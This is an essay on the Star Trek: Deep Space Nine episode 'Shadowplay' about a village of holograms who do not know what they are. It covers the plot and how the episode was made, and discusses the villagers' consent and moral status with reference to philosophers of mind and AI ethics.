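# "Shadowplay" (Star Trek: Deep Space Nine, 1994) and its village of holograms who do not know what they are

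## What happens in "Shadowplay", and how was it made?

"Shadowplay" is the sixteenth episode of the second season of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, an American science-fiction TV series that ran from 1993 to 1999. Robert Hewitt Wolfe wrote it, Robert Scheerer directed it, and it first aired in February 1994. Two officers from a space station visit a remote village whose people are vanishing one by one. They discover that the villagers are holograms, projections run by a computer, who believe they are flesh and blood. The old man who made them says they only seem to think and feel. When the machine that runs them breaks down, he is ready to give them up, but one of the officers persuades him not to.

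### The series and its holograms

*Deep Space Nine* is set in the 24th century on a space station of the same name. The station is near the planet Bajor, at the mouth of a wormhole that provides a shortcut to the Gamma Quadrant, a distant and little-explored region of space. Its chief of security, Odo (René Auberjonois), is a shapeshifter who does not know where he came from. His natural form is liquid, but he spends his days as a man with a smooth, half-finished face. The science officer, Jadzia Dax (Terry Farrell), looks like a young woman but carries inside her a much older creature with the memories of its former hosts. By her count, she has lived seven lifetimes. She loves gossip, but Odo does not.

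A hologram in Star Trek can be solid to the touch, and it can take the form of a person who walks around and holds a conversation. Characters usually meet holograms in a holodeck, a room with a grid of projectors. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-written Star Trek encyclopedia, force fields hold photons in place so that projected objects seem solid. The equipment also makes some real matter, such as snow, which can last a little while outside the room. On Deep Space Nine, the barkeeper, Quark, owns several of these rooms, called holosuites. SlashFilm's *How Does Star Trek's Holodeck Actually Work?* describes them as smaller holodecks for sexual purposes, though in "Shadowplay" two people use one for a ball game.

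The holographic village in "Shadowplay" has run for decades in an open valley, where its people marry and have children. It has no walls or door, whereas someone who enters a holodeck normally knows it and can end the program and walk out.

### The village

In Tracy Hemenover's scene-by-scene *Episode Synopsis* for TrekCore, the story begins with Dax and Odo on a small ship in the Gamma Quadrant. Dax has orders to investigate an unusual particle field, and Odo has come along hoping to find a clue to his origins. They find that the field consists of omicron particles, which form only in certain matter-antimatter reactions, and that it fills a single valley on one planet. They beam down (travel by transporter, a device that moves people from place to place in moments) and arrive at night in a small village with a large machine in its square. While Dax is examining the machine, a big man in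 robes points a weapon at them.

Colyus (Kenneth Mars) has the title of Protector and serves as the village policeman. Twenty-two of his people have disappeared since the fall, the latest only six hours before, and he has no idea how. He suspects the visitors only because they are strangers. Odo beams up to the ship and back to show that the visitors could leave whenever they liked, then offers to help.

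The latest to vanish is Anetra, the daughter of an old man, Rurigan (Kenneth Tobey), who is oddly sure that nobody will ever find her or the others. Anetra's own daughter, Taya (Noley Thornton), was the last to see her. Taya is ten, and Odo's face frightens her. When he tries to talk to her again the next morning, she asks him questions too, and he tells her that he is a shapeshifter who is not very good at faces. She says he must be a changeling, a word she knows from folk tales. TrekCore's *Episode Trivia* includes one of these tales, in which the Great Minra dares an evil changeling to become something as small as a loaf of greenbread, then eats him.

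Taya thinks a changeling would have many friends. Odo tells her that when he was younger, people pretended to be his friends so they could see him turn into a chair or an animal, but none of them cared about him. She asks him to prove that he is a changeling and he declines, but the talk has won her over. Her father died when she was four, her mother is missing, and Odo has never known his parents. He promises to do everything he can to find her mother.

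Taya leads the visitors to the edge of the valley, farther than any villager goes, where a borrowed scanner and then her forearm disappear as they cross an invisible line. Dax examines the machine in the square and finds that it is a holographic generator, not the reactor the villagers believe it to be. It projects the whole village, including the people, and stores their memories. Villagers have been vanishing because one of its components is failing. Dax must shut the generator down to repair it, and if it does not restart, the village will be permanently lost. The villagers meet in the square and agree to the risk, with Rurigan giving final approval.

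Dax switches the generator off, and the houses and people vanish. Rurigan is still standing in the empty valley, and he tells the two visitors that he is as real as they are.

Rurigan comes from Yadera Prime, where he was happy until the Dominion, the great power of the Gamma Quadrant, took the planet over and changed the way its people lived. Nearly thirty years ago, he moved to an uninhabited planet and used the generator to recreate what he had lost. Memory Alpha's *Rurigan* dates the fall of Yadera Prime to 2340 and Dax and Odo's visit to 2370. The village was holographic from the start, and Rurigan is the only organic inhabitant it has ever had. His daughter and granddaughter are holograms too. He has watched the villagers marry, raise children and grow old, and he says he sometimes forgot that they were holograms.

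His grievance is the loss of a way of life, and the village is his attempt to get it back. He does not seem to have fled a slaughter. The M0vie Blog's *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine – Shadowplay* (2013) points out that nothing in his account indicates that his family died, and that he was free enough to leave.

Rurigan did not try to repair the generator either. Keith R.A. DeCandido's Tor.com column, *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine Rewatch* (2013), takes the breakdown as evidence that nobody had maintained it. In *Review: DS9 – Shadowplay*, a more impatient reviewer asks why Rurigan can't fix it himself instead of repeating that the missing will never return. The episode doesn't explain why. Perhaps he could program the generator without understanding its hardware. Resignation would also fit his mood. He has already told Odo that he is dying, and once the village is gone, he considers the matter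 closed and asks Dax and Odo to take him back to Yadera Prime.

Odo argues that Taya would call herself real if anyone asked her, presses Rurigan until the old man admits that he loves her, and tells him that he cannot turn his back on the villagers now. Rurigan relents. Dax makes the repair, and before she restarts the generator, Rurigan asks her and Odo never to tell the others that he is different from them. They agree, and he takes his place again. The village returns with all twenty-two missing villagers, and Taya runs to her mother. Colyus wonders aloud who could have created it all. Odo says that whoever it was did a fine job, and Rurigan looks at him gratefully. Taya is sorry to see Odo go and hopes that he will find his parents too. Before leaving, Odo turns back, becomes a copy of the spinning top she has been playing with, spins for a moment, and resumes his usual shape.

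Rurigan's story on television ends there, but according to Memory Alpha, a sourcebook for the role-playing game *Star Trek Adventures* continues it. In it, he uses his ship's transporter to dissolve his body, moves his memories and personality into the generator's program, and lives on as a hologram among the others.

Two other plots take place on the station. Quark wants to sell some museum pieces that his cousin Kono has stolen, so he distracts Major Kira, the station's Bajoran first officer, by arranging a visit from Bareil, a priest she likes. Kira enjoys the visit, kisses Bareil and catches Kono. Jake Sisko, the station commander's teenage son, starts work under the engineer Miles O'Brien and finally tells his father that he does not want to join Starfleet, his father's service. DeCandido finds deception and false appearances in all three plots. Quark uses a handsome visitor to distract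 Kira, and Jake hides the truth from his father much as Rurigan hides it from the village. DeCandido extends the idea to the investigators, one a liquid in the shape of a man and the other a very old mind in a young body. The parallel with Jake is the loosest of these, since Jake dreads disappointing his father and has deceived him only by keeping quiet.

Rurigan's story also connects to the longer plot of the series. DeCandido counts its mention of the Dominion as the third in the series, and TrekCore lists it as the last before the Dominion appears in person at the end of the season. The M0vie Blog adds that no earlier episode had mentioned both the Dominion and the changelings, and that the writers did not decide what Odo's people were until the break before the third season. They then made the changelings the rulers of the Dominion, which means that Odo, who pleads with Rurigan on behalf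 of the village, belongs to the species responsible for the loss of Rurigan's first home.

### The making of the episode

Sources differ by a day on when the episode aired. TrekCore and DeCandido give 20 February 1994, while the reviewer Jamahl Epsicokhan gives 21 February. The difference is probably due to syndication. *Deep Space Nine* had no fixed slot on a national network. Its distributor sold it to local stations, which showed each new episode on different days of the same week. Inverse dates a later episode, "Hard Time", only to the week of April 15, 1996.

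Wolfe was in his second year on the writing staff, which he had joined after selling Star Trek a story set in a holodeck. In Carlos Miranda's *How To Make an Episode of Deep Space Nine*, an interview for StarTrek.com, he recalls that this story, "A Fistful of Datas", was his first sale to Star Trek and trapped a character in a holodeck where every figure had turned into the android Data. He also describes how the staff worked. The writers met to discuss the general shape of an episode, and one of them wrote it up in five to seven pages of prose. They then spent two or three days working out every scene together. The writer turned the result into an outline of about ten pages and ideally had two weeks to write the script, which colleagues read and the senior writers revised. An episode took ten to twelve weeks from idea to completion.

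"Shadowplay" changed a great deal during development. TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes* traces Wolfe's original plot to a remark by Ira Steven Behr, a senior writer and producer who later ran the series. Behr had wondered how frightening the future would be once people could no longer tell what was real. In the plot Wolfe came up with, O'Brien and Dax are locked in a virtual-reality prison. They escape, realize they are still inside, and escape again. In the closing scene, O'Brien's wife, Keiko, remarks how good it is for him to be back. He replies that he doesn't know whether he is back, and adds, "I'm never gonna know." The episode was to fade out after that line.

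TrekCore gives no source for these recollections. It credits its production notes for another episode to the *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine Companion*, Terry Erdmann's guide to the series, so the "Shadowplay" material probably comes from the same book. Wolfe also talks about the episode in *Section 31: Hidden File 02*, an interview in the second-season extras.

The episode's working title was "Persistence of Vision", an old name for the way an image seems to linger in the eye after its source has gone. *Star Trek: Voyager*, the next series, later used the title for an episode.

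Between the two versions, the doubt about reality moved from the heroes to the people they meet. In the prison plot, O'Brien has a body and a family somewhere outside, but he cannot find out whether he has got back to them. The prison could fake the result of any test, and the audience would have ended the hour knowing no more than he did. The villagers have no outside life to return to. They discover that they, as well as their surroundings, are projections, and they can confirm it by walking to the edge of the valley. Viewers never have to doubt the world that Dax and Odo come from, so the story can focus on what the two of them, and Rurigan, owe to the projected people. Unlike O'Brien, Rurigan entered the false world on purpose and knows where he is.

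The series returned to the idea of O'Brien in an unreal prison two years later. In "Hard Time", which Wolfe scripted, O'Brien is punished with implanted memories of a jail sentence. As Inverse notes, the episode reveals that the memories are false before the opening titles, then focuses on the damage they do. It is uncertain whether the abandoned plot influenced the episode.

The casting suited the gentler story. Behr had always wanted to work with Kenneth Tobey, whom a reader commenting at Doux Reviews (2016) remembered fondly as the Air Force captain in the 1951 film *The Thing from Another World*. Noley Thornton, who plays a hologram in "Shadowplay", had already appeared in the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Imaginary Friend" as a girl whose invented playmate takes solid form. Auberjonois had a theory about Odo's line to Thornton's character about faces. He thought Odo could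 copy a rat or a chair exactly because a model exists, but could not make a face of his own while he did not understand who he was.

In remarks that TrekCore reproduces, Behr recalled that when the producers saw the finished episode, they decided that Odo and a child together were "a winner". He found the idea of a man making this world for himself "actually quite sweet". He admitted that *Deep Space Nine* was not known for sweetness, but he thought a series had to attempt it now and then, and he said they would do it again.

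## How can the villagers not know what they are, and what changes when they learn it?

For nearly thirty years the villagers lived around the machine that projected them and took it for a power plant. Memory Alpha describes the reactor as a disguise. It was a good one because a village needs power, so nobody wonders why the plant is there. Several other things also kept the villagers from learning that they were holograms.

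### What hides the truth

The villagers' instruments are projections too. The omicron particles interfere with Dax's scanner, but in TrekCore's synopsis Colyus says the villagers' scanners never have any trouble, and he lends her his. Nobody in the village owns an instrument from outside, so Colyus has nothing to check his scanner against. Presumably it registers a projected villager as an ordinary living person, or a doctor would have noticed long ago. DeCandido recounts that Odo picked up no signs of life before landing. That was a warning Colyus never got, though the particle field might have been masking any life signs.

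Colyus was looking for a kidnapper, so he used his scanner to check for traces of a transporter. He found none because nobody had beamed the missing people away.

Colyus has also searched for the twenty-two missing people only inside the valley, and it has not occurred to him to look past the trees. Taya tells Odo that nobody ever leaves the valley because everything they need is there. Rurigan, whom the villagers know as one of the colony's founders, says there is nowhere to go and guarantees that the missing people are not out there. The M0vie Blog picks out an earlier hint in how quickly Colyus drops the subject when the visitors suggest he come to their station and check their story. He may simply have decided to believe them, but his reaction fits how he behaves throughout.

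At the village meeting, Colyus guesses that someone programmed the villagers to stay so that they would never learn the truth, though the episode never confirms this. Contentment and trust in the founder's word might keep people at home in ordinary times, but they hardly explain why a policeman never thinks of searching farther afield. If Colyus is right, the programming limits what the villagers think of doing but doesn't physically stop them from walking to the edge. Taya reaches the last trees without difficulty, and the others go to the edge once the visitors give them a reason. A fence would have made people curious about the other side. The programming may also have kept them safe, since a villager who crossed the edge might have had no way to return.

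Nothing in the course of their lives reveals that they are holograms either. Villagers marry, have children who take after both parents, grow old and die. Readers of DeCandido's column have wondered about details such as whether holograms use the toilet. One of them, Thierafhal, suggests that the villagers' programming could stop them from finding any gap in their lives strange, just as it stops them from wondering about the valley. This could explain almost any plot hole, so it is a weak explanation, but it fits what Colyus says.

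Even the machine's breakdown looks like a crime, because only people disappear. In a 2002 review, Tracy Hemenover asks why buildings and objects never do, and the episode gives no reason. If a wall or a well had gone missing, someone might have suspected the machine.

### The scanner, the arm and the cloak

Three pieces of evidence show the villagers what they are. The first two come at the edge of the valley, where the scanner vanishes and so does Taya's forearm, along with the branch of berries she is holding out. The script, which The M0vie Blog quotes, has her look at the arm "in curiosity, apparently in no pain" as it gradually returns. The third comes back in the square, when Dax adjusts the generator and makes Colyus's cloak vanish and return.

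The scanner's disappearance is revealing because Dax, who is holding it, is organic, so her hand remains. If Colyus had carried the scanner across the line, his hand would have disappeared too. He could still have thrown the scanner or a stone across and watched it disappear in the air.

Any villager could have reached past the trees and seen an arm disappear and come back, as Taya did, but that would have been hard to interpret by itself. It might have meant that the place was dangerous or enchanted. The contrast with Dax and Odo, who cross the same line and stay whole, makes the meaning plain. Before they came, only Rurigan, the one inhabitant who is not a hologram, could have provided that contrast, and he told Odo that he had never left the village either.

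The villagers could not have switched off the cloak themselves, because that required knowing what the machine was and how to adjust it. The cloak is also the weakest of the three pieces of evidence that the villagers are holograms, since a flesh-and-blood man could wear a projected cloak. Colyus remains sceptical until he hears about Taya's arm and goes to the edge himself. By the time of the meeting, every villager has seen a demonstration there.

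The M0vie Blog finds it puzzling that the branch vanished along with the arm. The simplest explanation is that the branch came from a holographic berry bush, but then the episode doesn't explain what Rurigan has been eating for thirty years.

### Whether the missing villagers died

The missing villagers were suspended, much as Taya's arm was for a few seconds, rather than killed or captured as the others feared. The generator stores the villagers' memories separately from the particle field that gives them their bodies, so the memories survive when the part controlling the field fails. When Dax restarts the generator, all twenty-two return. Rurigan had told Taya that her mother, Anetra, was never coming back, but Anetra returns as the mother Taya remembers. It is unclear from the episode whether the missing noticed any time passing.

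During the repair, everyone except Rurigan is in the same condition. If the generator had not restarted, the villagers would have stayed suspended, as they had been since Dax switched it off, and nothing new would have happened to them at the moment of failure. It would be natural to date their deaths from the loss of their stored memories, since until then a better engineer or another generator might have brought them back. The episode mentions no copy of those memories, so in practice they might have been lost when the generator failed.

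This changes how Rurigan's request to go home looks. When he makes it, his daughter and granddaughter are no more lost than Anetra was that morning, and Dax has not yet tried to bring them back. If Rurigan had left then, he would have made their disappearance permanent.

### Who agrees to the shutdown

People asked to accept a dangerous procedure should know what it involves, what could go wrong and what will happen if they refuse. The villagers are well informed by that standard. They have seen the evidence, and they hear how the repair could fail and that without it they will go on vanishing until nobody is left. Dax could probably have switched them off without telling them, and if the restart had worked they might never have noticed. One of DeCandido's readers finds it strange that Dax and Odo never consider keeping quiet. But Dax and Odo could not have asked the villagers to take the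 risk without telling them that they were holograms.

The way the villagers decide is less satisfactory. In DeCandido's summary, no one objects, while according to Fanbase Press, a popular culture site, the townsfolk agree after a debate. In TrekCore's fuller account, Taya begs her grandfather to let Dax try, everyone looks to him, and he answers, "We can't go on like this." The villagers defer to an elder they trust, without knowing that he is the only one of them the shutdown cannot erase.

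He has a lot to lose, since everyone he loves will disappear. Still, he is deciding for people who risk ceasing to exist, while he risks bereavement. He has been so sure that the missing will never return that he may not even expect the repair to work. When he says "We can't go on like this", he may be hoping for a cure, or he may have had enough.

The villagers agreed to the chance that Dax might fail, but not to let Rurigan decide, once they were gone, whether she should try. Nobody mentioned that danger at the meeting because only Rurigan could have foreseen it. Their lives depend on his decision for as long as he argues with Odo.

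None of this makes the shutdown wrong. Refusing would have meant slowly losing everyone, the twenty-two missing people could not speak for themselves, and a single objector could not have stayed on while Dax repaired the rest. The villagers had good reason to agree, and probably would have done so without Rurigan. But the decision was flawed because they left it to him under a false impression of what he was risking.

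### Rurigan's secret

By the time the village is repaired, its people have learned that they are holograms and that somebody made them. They still do not know that Rurigan is organic or that he is their maker, and Dax and Odo have promised him not to tell them.

There is a decent case for keeping the promise. Rurigan is dying and wants to spend the time he has left as a father, a grandfather and a neighbour. If the villagers learned who he was, they might revere or resent him, and either would spoil that. His body is his own business. The visitors are about to leave and would not have to live with the results of telling. The promise also binds only the two of them, so Rurigan can still tell his family whenever he likes.

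But the secret is also about the villagers. When Colyus wonders who created them, Rurigan, who did, is standing beside him. If someone did shape what the villagers can think of doing, Rurigan could tell them what else he arranged. They have a fair claim to know that, and a stronger one than any claim to know what he is made of.

Keeping Rurigan's secret also has a practical drawback. Another of DeCandido's readers, Jason, asks what will happen in fifty years when the machine starts to fail again. Now that the villagers know they are holograms, they can watch for trouble. But Dax had to turn the whole generator off to mend it, and a hologram who did the same would vanish before finishing the repair. Unless the villagers can automate the restart, someone organic has to be there to turn the generator back on. Rurigan could do this while he lives, but the villagers don't know he is organic.

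The secret may not last. The villagers now know a simple test for telling a hologram from an organic person, and anyone could ask Rurigan to put his hand out past the trees. When he dies, his body will behave like no other in the village, and one reader wonders what the villagers will make of it. On balance, Odo and Dax can defend their silence as a favour to a dying man, provided he uses the time to tell the others himself, but Rurigan's own silence would be harder to defend.

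### Are they too calm?

Some viewers are bothered by how calmly the villagers take the news that they are holograms. A 2024 post on the blog Rebel Black Dot complains that they more or less shrug, and argues that beings with minds would feel anguish on learning that they were not flesh and blood. Since the villagers feel none, the post concludes that they must be programs that only simulate emotion, and that the episode refutes its own message. Mark Oshiro, who reviews television at Mark Watches, was also uneasy but did not draw that conclusion. He noticed one burst of anger and wanted to know why nobody was having an existential crisis.

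Reviewers disagree about how strongly the villagers react. DeCandido describes Colyus as devastated and the villagers as "scared and angry" before they come round. Oshiro finds everyone in this plot muted from the start, the villagers, Dax, Odo and Rurigan alike. He says Colyus talks about the disappearances like a man who has mislaid a tool. If the organic characters are as subdued as the holographic ones, any calm in the villagers' reaction comes from how the episode was written and acted, and cannot be used to tell the two groups apart.

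The villagers are also worried about their vanishing neighbours, and the stranger who brings the bad news is offering to bring those neighbours back. Viewers see the villagers for only a few minutes after the restart, during a reunion, and grief and dread often take longer to appear.

A deeper fault in the argument is that anguish would have proved no more than calm does. A sceptic could dismiss a hologram's tears as programmed, just as he dismisses its calm. Rurigan may have made his villagers placid, which would be a reason to worry about how freely they agreed to the shutdown. It would not show that they lack minds, since placid people have them too.

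The Fanbase Press reviewer likes the ending for the same reason it bothers the others. The reviewer enjoys Colyus's cheerful remark that being a hologram will take some getting used to, and approves that there is "no angsting about it". This reading relies heavily on one good-humoured man at a happy moment and leaves out the frightened crowd. But Colyus may be sensible, since his friends are back, his village is standing, and it isn't clear what he has lost.

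### Whether the village was ever unreal

Rurigan would say that Colyus has lost everything, because none of it was real. The philosopher David Chalmers has spent two decades arguing against that kind of view. His essay *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2005) starts from the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in vats and feed them a simulated world. Chalmers holds that someone who has always lived in such a world has largely correct beliefs about it.

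He reaches this conclusion by restating what it would mean to be in a matrix. Physical processes would be computations at bottom, our minds would be separate from those processes but interact with them, and beings outside our space and time would have created our world. These claims are about what the world is made of and where it came from, and none of them implies that there are no tables. Someone who learned that they were true would learn something surprising about tables. Prospect's *Where simulation ends and reality begins*, an interview with Chalmers, compares this to the discovery in physics that solid objects are largely empty space.

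The village is in one way an easier case than the Matrix, because its houses stand in an actual valley and a visitor can bump into them. The philosopher Terry Horgan has objected to Chalmers that nothing inside a computer simulation meets the conditions for counting as space, so people in one would be wrong whenever they thought that one thing was next to another. Chalmers replies in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024) that this judgment rests more on theory than on any clear intuition. Whichever of them is right, the objection doesn't apply to the village, because Taya stands in the same space as Odo and is right when she believes that he is beside her.

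The village fits Chalmers's claim less well in other ways. His claim is about a "perfect simulation", and this one has an edge and a faulty part. He also has in mind people who have been inside all their lives. Taya has, but Colyus looks much older than the village. If Rurigan created him as an adult and he remembers a childhood, that childhood never happened. The villagers were also wrong about the reactor, and they still wrongly think Rurigan is a hologram like them.

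In a talk at the Collège de France, the philosopher Benoit Gaultier (2023) questioned how much Chalmers's conclusion is worth. He suggested that if simulated people's everyday beliefs are true for the reasons Chalmers gives, then their beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality are also true. Yet they could still be ignorant of that nature, because a true belief is not necessarily knowledge. Colyus shows why this ignorance matters. He was right that his village had a square with a machine in it and that his neighbours were disappearing. But he did not know what any of them were made of, so he hunted for a kidnapper when the cause was the machine.

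Dax's discovery shows that the villagers were wrong about what their world is made of, but not that they were wrong to think it existed. Their houses are as solid as before, but the villagers now know how easily they could lose them.

Chalmers's argument only partly supports Odo, though. In the Prospect interview, he says that a virtual cat is a real virtual cat, though not a biological one. By the same reasoning, Taya is a real hologram. Rurigan could accept that and still say that she only seems to think and feel.

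## Does Odo's argument show that the villagers have moral status?

A being has moral status if it counts for its own sake, so that mistreating it wrongs the being itself and not only its owner or friends. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a rock as an example of something without moral status, because a person may crush it without any concern for the rock itself. Rurigan thinks the villagers also lack moral status, whatever they look like. Odo has to change Rurigan's mind in the empty valley, while the villagers exist only as stored memories.

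### The exchange

Odo asks what will happen to Taya and the other villagers if Rurigan leaves, and Rurigan says they are not real. In TrekCore's account, Odo partly agrees, saying, "Maybe by our definition, Taya's not real." Her memories are in a computer, and her body is made of omicron particles. But he doubts that "our definition of life" is the only valid one, and he is sure Taya would call herself real if asked. "She thinks, she feels," he says. Rurigan answers, "She only seems to," and adds that it is all an illusion he created.

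Odo never replies to that directly. With Dax's support, he argues that Taya is a combination of her parents, just as an organic child is. He then says he has seen Rurigan hold Taya's hand when she was sad and comfort her when she was frightened. In the dialogue TrekCore reproduces, Rurigan explains that he didn't want to see her get hurt. Odo asks why that matters if she isn't real, and Rurigan says, "It matters to me." Odo asks why he should care if a hologram cries, and Rurigan says, "Because... I love her." Odo tells him that Taya is real to both of them, that all the villagers are real, and that Rurigan can't turn his back on them now.

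Some of Odo's five arguments offer an intrinsic ground for moral status, meaning a reason that lies in Taya herself, such as her capacity to feel. Others offer a relational ground, meaning a reason that lies in someone else's relationship to her.

| Argument | Odo's claim | Ground it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of life | Our definition may not be the only valid one | None, but it answers an objection |
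| Self-report | Taya would say she is real | Intrinsic |
| Behaviour | She thinks and feels | Intrinsic |
| Origin | She combines her parents, like an organic child | Either, depending on how one reads it |
| Love | Rurigan comforts her because he loves her | Relational |

### What Taya is made of and where she came from

Odo slightly changes the subject when he brings up the definition of life. Rurigan has said that Taya isn't real, which is different from saying that she isn't alive, since a stone is real but not alive. Showing that she is alive also wouldn't be enough to give her much moral status, because moss is alive and people owe it little.

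Still, the facts Odo concedes about the computer and the particles concern what Taya is made of, and he is right to doubt that they settle anything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their material. They argue that rejecting this principle would be like racism, since silicon and carbon matter no more in themselves than skin colour does. Odo also has a stake in the principle. The M0vie Blog remarks that he is not exactly flesh and blood either, so any other moral would have seemed a little hypocritical.

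But the principle applies only to beings that have the same experience, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky say explicitly that it does not imply a digital computer could be conscious. Rurigan could accept the principle, because he claims that Taya has no experience at all.

The argument from origin works better as a reply to Rurigan's boast that he created the illusion. Fanbase Press takes Odo to mean that the program has itself been creating people, including Taya. If so, Rurigan got to know her by watching her grow up, as any grandfather would, rather than by inventing her as a novelist invents a character. Having built the village then gives him less authority than he assumes about what goes on inside her. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe makers in a similar position, the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. They could not have put in a good move for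 every position by hand, and if they had tried, the computer would have played no better than they did. To get a stronger player, they had to give up predicting its moves, though a machine can surprise its makers without feeling anything.

Taya's origin does not give her moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's second principle is that beings with the same functionality and experience have the same status, however they came into existence. Under this principle, neither being artificial nor having had parents changes Taya's status. Odo should welcome that, because Colyus looks too old to have been born in the village and would matter less than Taya if being born there counted.

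### Whether she thinks and feels

Odo is probably right that Taya would call herself real, but she would say so whether or not she had an inner life, because anyone imitating a village child would make the imitation say such things. Until she learned she was a hologram, she would also have said, sincerely or not, that she was flesh and blood. Her word would be stronger evidence if she described something about her inner life that the programmer had no reason to include.

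Taya's behaviour is richer evidence. She grieves for her mother, loses her fear of Odo and feels sorry for him when he says he had no real friends. People ordinarily credit each other with feelings on this sort of evidence, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that other human beings also have brains like ours. An artificial mind might behave as we do but work quite differently inside.

The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for taking seriously the possibility that a program could act as if it had a mind without having one. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2015) summarizes it. Someone who knows only English sits in a room. People outside pass in Chinese characters, and the person inside looks them up in a vast table and passes back the characters it prescribes. With a good enough table, the people outside would think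 they were dealing with a fluent speaker, even though the person inside understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols, which is what a conventional computer program does, is not enough for conscious understanding. Rurigan could similarly say that the generator produces his granddaughter's tears without her feeling any sadness.

The objection that simulated sadness need not be real sadness is often illustrated with a computer model of a storm, which gets nobody wet. The comparison fits the village poorly, because the projections have many of the effects of the things they imitate, and a storm from Rurigan's generator would presumably soak a visitor. However, Odo cannot check whether a villager feels sad in the way he can check whether a coat is wet.

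Searle's argument doesn't prove Rurigan right, either. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that Searle saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand English or Chinese, and that he allowed that later research might avoid his objection by going beyond formal symbol manipulation. The episode barely explains how the villagers think. Searle's argument supports Rurigan if they are ordinary programs, but leaves the matter open if the generator does something closer to what a brain does.

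Odo could have offered himself as a counterexample. He is a liquid with no obvious equivalent of a brain, yet Rurigan never suggests that Odo only seems to care about Taya. One reply is that nobody built Odo to imitate a person with feelings, whereas the generator was built to imitate Rurigan's old neighbours. That makes behaviour better evidence of feelings in Odo's case than in Taya's. But Odo can't be sure that nobody built him that way, since he doesn't know where he came from.

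Television makes it especially hard for viewers to be fair to Rurigan, because they are watching a human child, Noley Thornton, and responding to her face. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn against this kind of reaction with the example of ASIMO, a small Honda robot. It had big dark eyes, and it danced and kicked footballs at Disneyland. After watching it perform, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, though he believed it could feel no more than a laptop. He and Garza add that poor science fiction on film and television often relies on such superficial cues.

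Rurigan's answer also fails to separate sentience from sapience, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky do. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain. Sapience covers the abilities that go with higher intelligence, such as acting for reasons. "She only seems to" is a reasonable doubt about Taya's feelings, but a much weaker one about whether the villagers reason. At the meeting, Colyus infers from the evidence that someone may have programmed them to stay in the valley, and it is hard to say what more reasoning would require. Searle would still deny that Colyus understands what he is saying, but the villagers do think in the looser, more usual sense of the word.

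Schwitzgebel and Garza observe that rational capacities matter most for moral status on a broadly Kantian view, while the capacity for pleasure and pain matters most on a utilitarian view. A Kantian might therefore side with Odo even if Rurigan were right about Taya's feelings. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a person who is sapient but has no experiences would have any moral status. They give no answer, and say that the question has received little attention because people ordinarily assume that a person is sentient.

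None of this proves that Taya feels anything, but Rurigan has still made a strong claim with little support. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that someone who thinks one being deserves less consideration than another should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. A lack of feeling would be a relevant difference, but the only support Rurigan offers for it is that he made the village.

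### What Rurigan's love proves

Rurigan gives in when he admits that he loves Taya, and Odo never returns to the question of whether her feelings are an illusion. Rurigan's admission doesn't settle that question as clearly as the scene makes it seem.

One interpretation treats Rurigan's love as evidence. In a Wikipedia plot summary quoted in New Savanna's *Fictional commitments* (2019), Odo argues that Rurigan could not have developed feelings for the villagers if they were not real. This is plainly false as a general rule, since people grow attached to characters in novels and to stuffed animals. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with a small stock of prepared responses, and some of its users spent long periods confiding in it. Rurigan's love is even weaker evidence because he built the village to replace the company he had lost. If the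 imitation was good, he would have come to love the villagers whether or not they felt anything.

Recent writers on AI disagree about how much attachment counts for. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that designers make artificial entities that evoke emotions appropriate to their capacities and moral status. A design can go wrong by evoking too much emotion, too little or the wrong kind, so the policy assumes that attachment can be a poor guide to moral status. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that designers could follow the policy only if they could already judge an entity's moral standing with reasonable confidence. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) do not claim that current AI systems are conscious, but they argue that people's relationships with such systems create obligations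 regardless. They cite an experiment by Ladak and colleagues with 1,163 participants, whose moral concern for an AI depended on whether it had a body, helped others, made its own decisions and expressed emotion. The experiment is good evidence of how people judge, but it doesn't show that they judge correctly. Taya would have all four features even if Rurigan were right about her.

Odo may have meant something simpler, that Rurigan does not believe what he is saying. A man who hurries to comfort a crying child seems to think that there is someone there to comfort. But people's feelings often don't match their beliefs. A filmgoer can weep for a character while knowing that the character is fictional. Rurigan told Odo and Dax that he sometimes forgot the villagers were holograms, and that explains the comforting without any hidden belief that they are real. At most, Odo has shown a tension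 between what Rurigan says and how he behaves, which Rurigan ought to think about.

The remaining possibility is that love gives Taya a moral claim whatever she is. DeCandido takes Odo's speech to mean that all that matters is whether someone loves the villagers, cares for them and wants them safe. Philosophers have defended relational views of moral status, though these seldom rest on love alone. According to Pasandi and Pasandi, David Gunkel argues that the search for a property that confers moral status has failed, and Mark Coeckelbergh holds that moral status arises from social practices. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe both as thinking that people decide together who belongs to the moral community, whereas others would say that people discover who belongs.

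A relational view suits the village well. Rurigan has treated its people as neighbours and family for nearly thirty years, and he can hardly deny now that they were. When he insists that Taya feels nothing, a relational philosopher can answer that he took on obligations to her long ago, whether or not she feels anything. This is the best case for Odo's closing words, and it explains why Rurigan finds them hard to resist.

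### A villager nobody loves

Suppose that one of the villagers is a bad-tempered weaver. He has no family, Rurigan can't stand him, and Odo never meets him. If the villagers matter because somebody loves them, Odo has given no reason to bring the weaver back, and Dax could leave him out of the restored village without wronging anyone. Odo wouldn't accept that. He has got to know one child and talked to a few adults, but he says that all the villagers are real. We wouldn't accept it among organic people either, because a friendless man's interests count as much as a popular man's.

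Relational philosophers can appeal to more than affection. The weaver sells cloth to his neighbours and belongs to their community. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that both psychological and social facts can bear on moral status, and they count parenthood, citizenship and membership of a community among the social facts, whether or not the people concerned appreciate them. But nearly all of the weaver's relationships are with other holograms. If Rurigan is right that none of them has an inner life, belonging to their village gives the weaver little if any moral protection.

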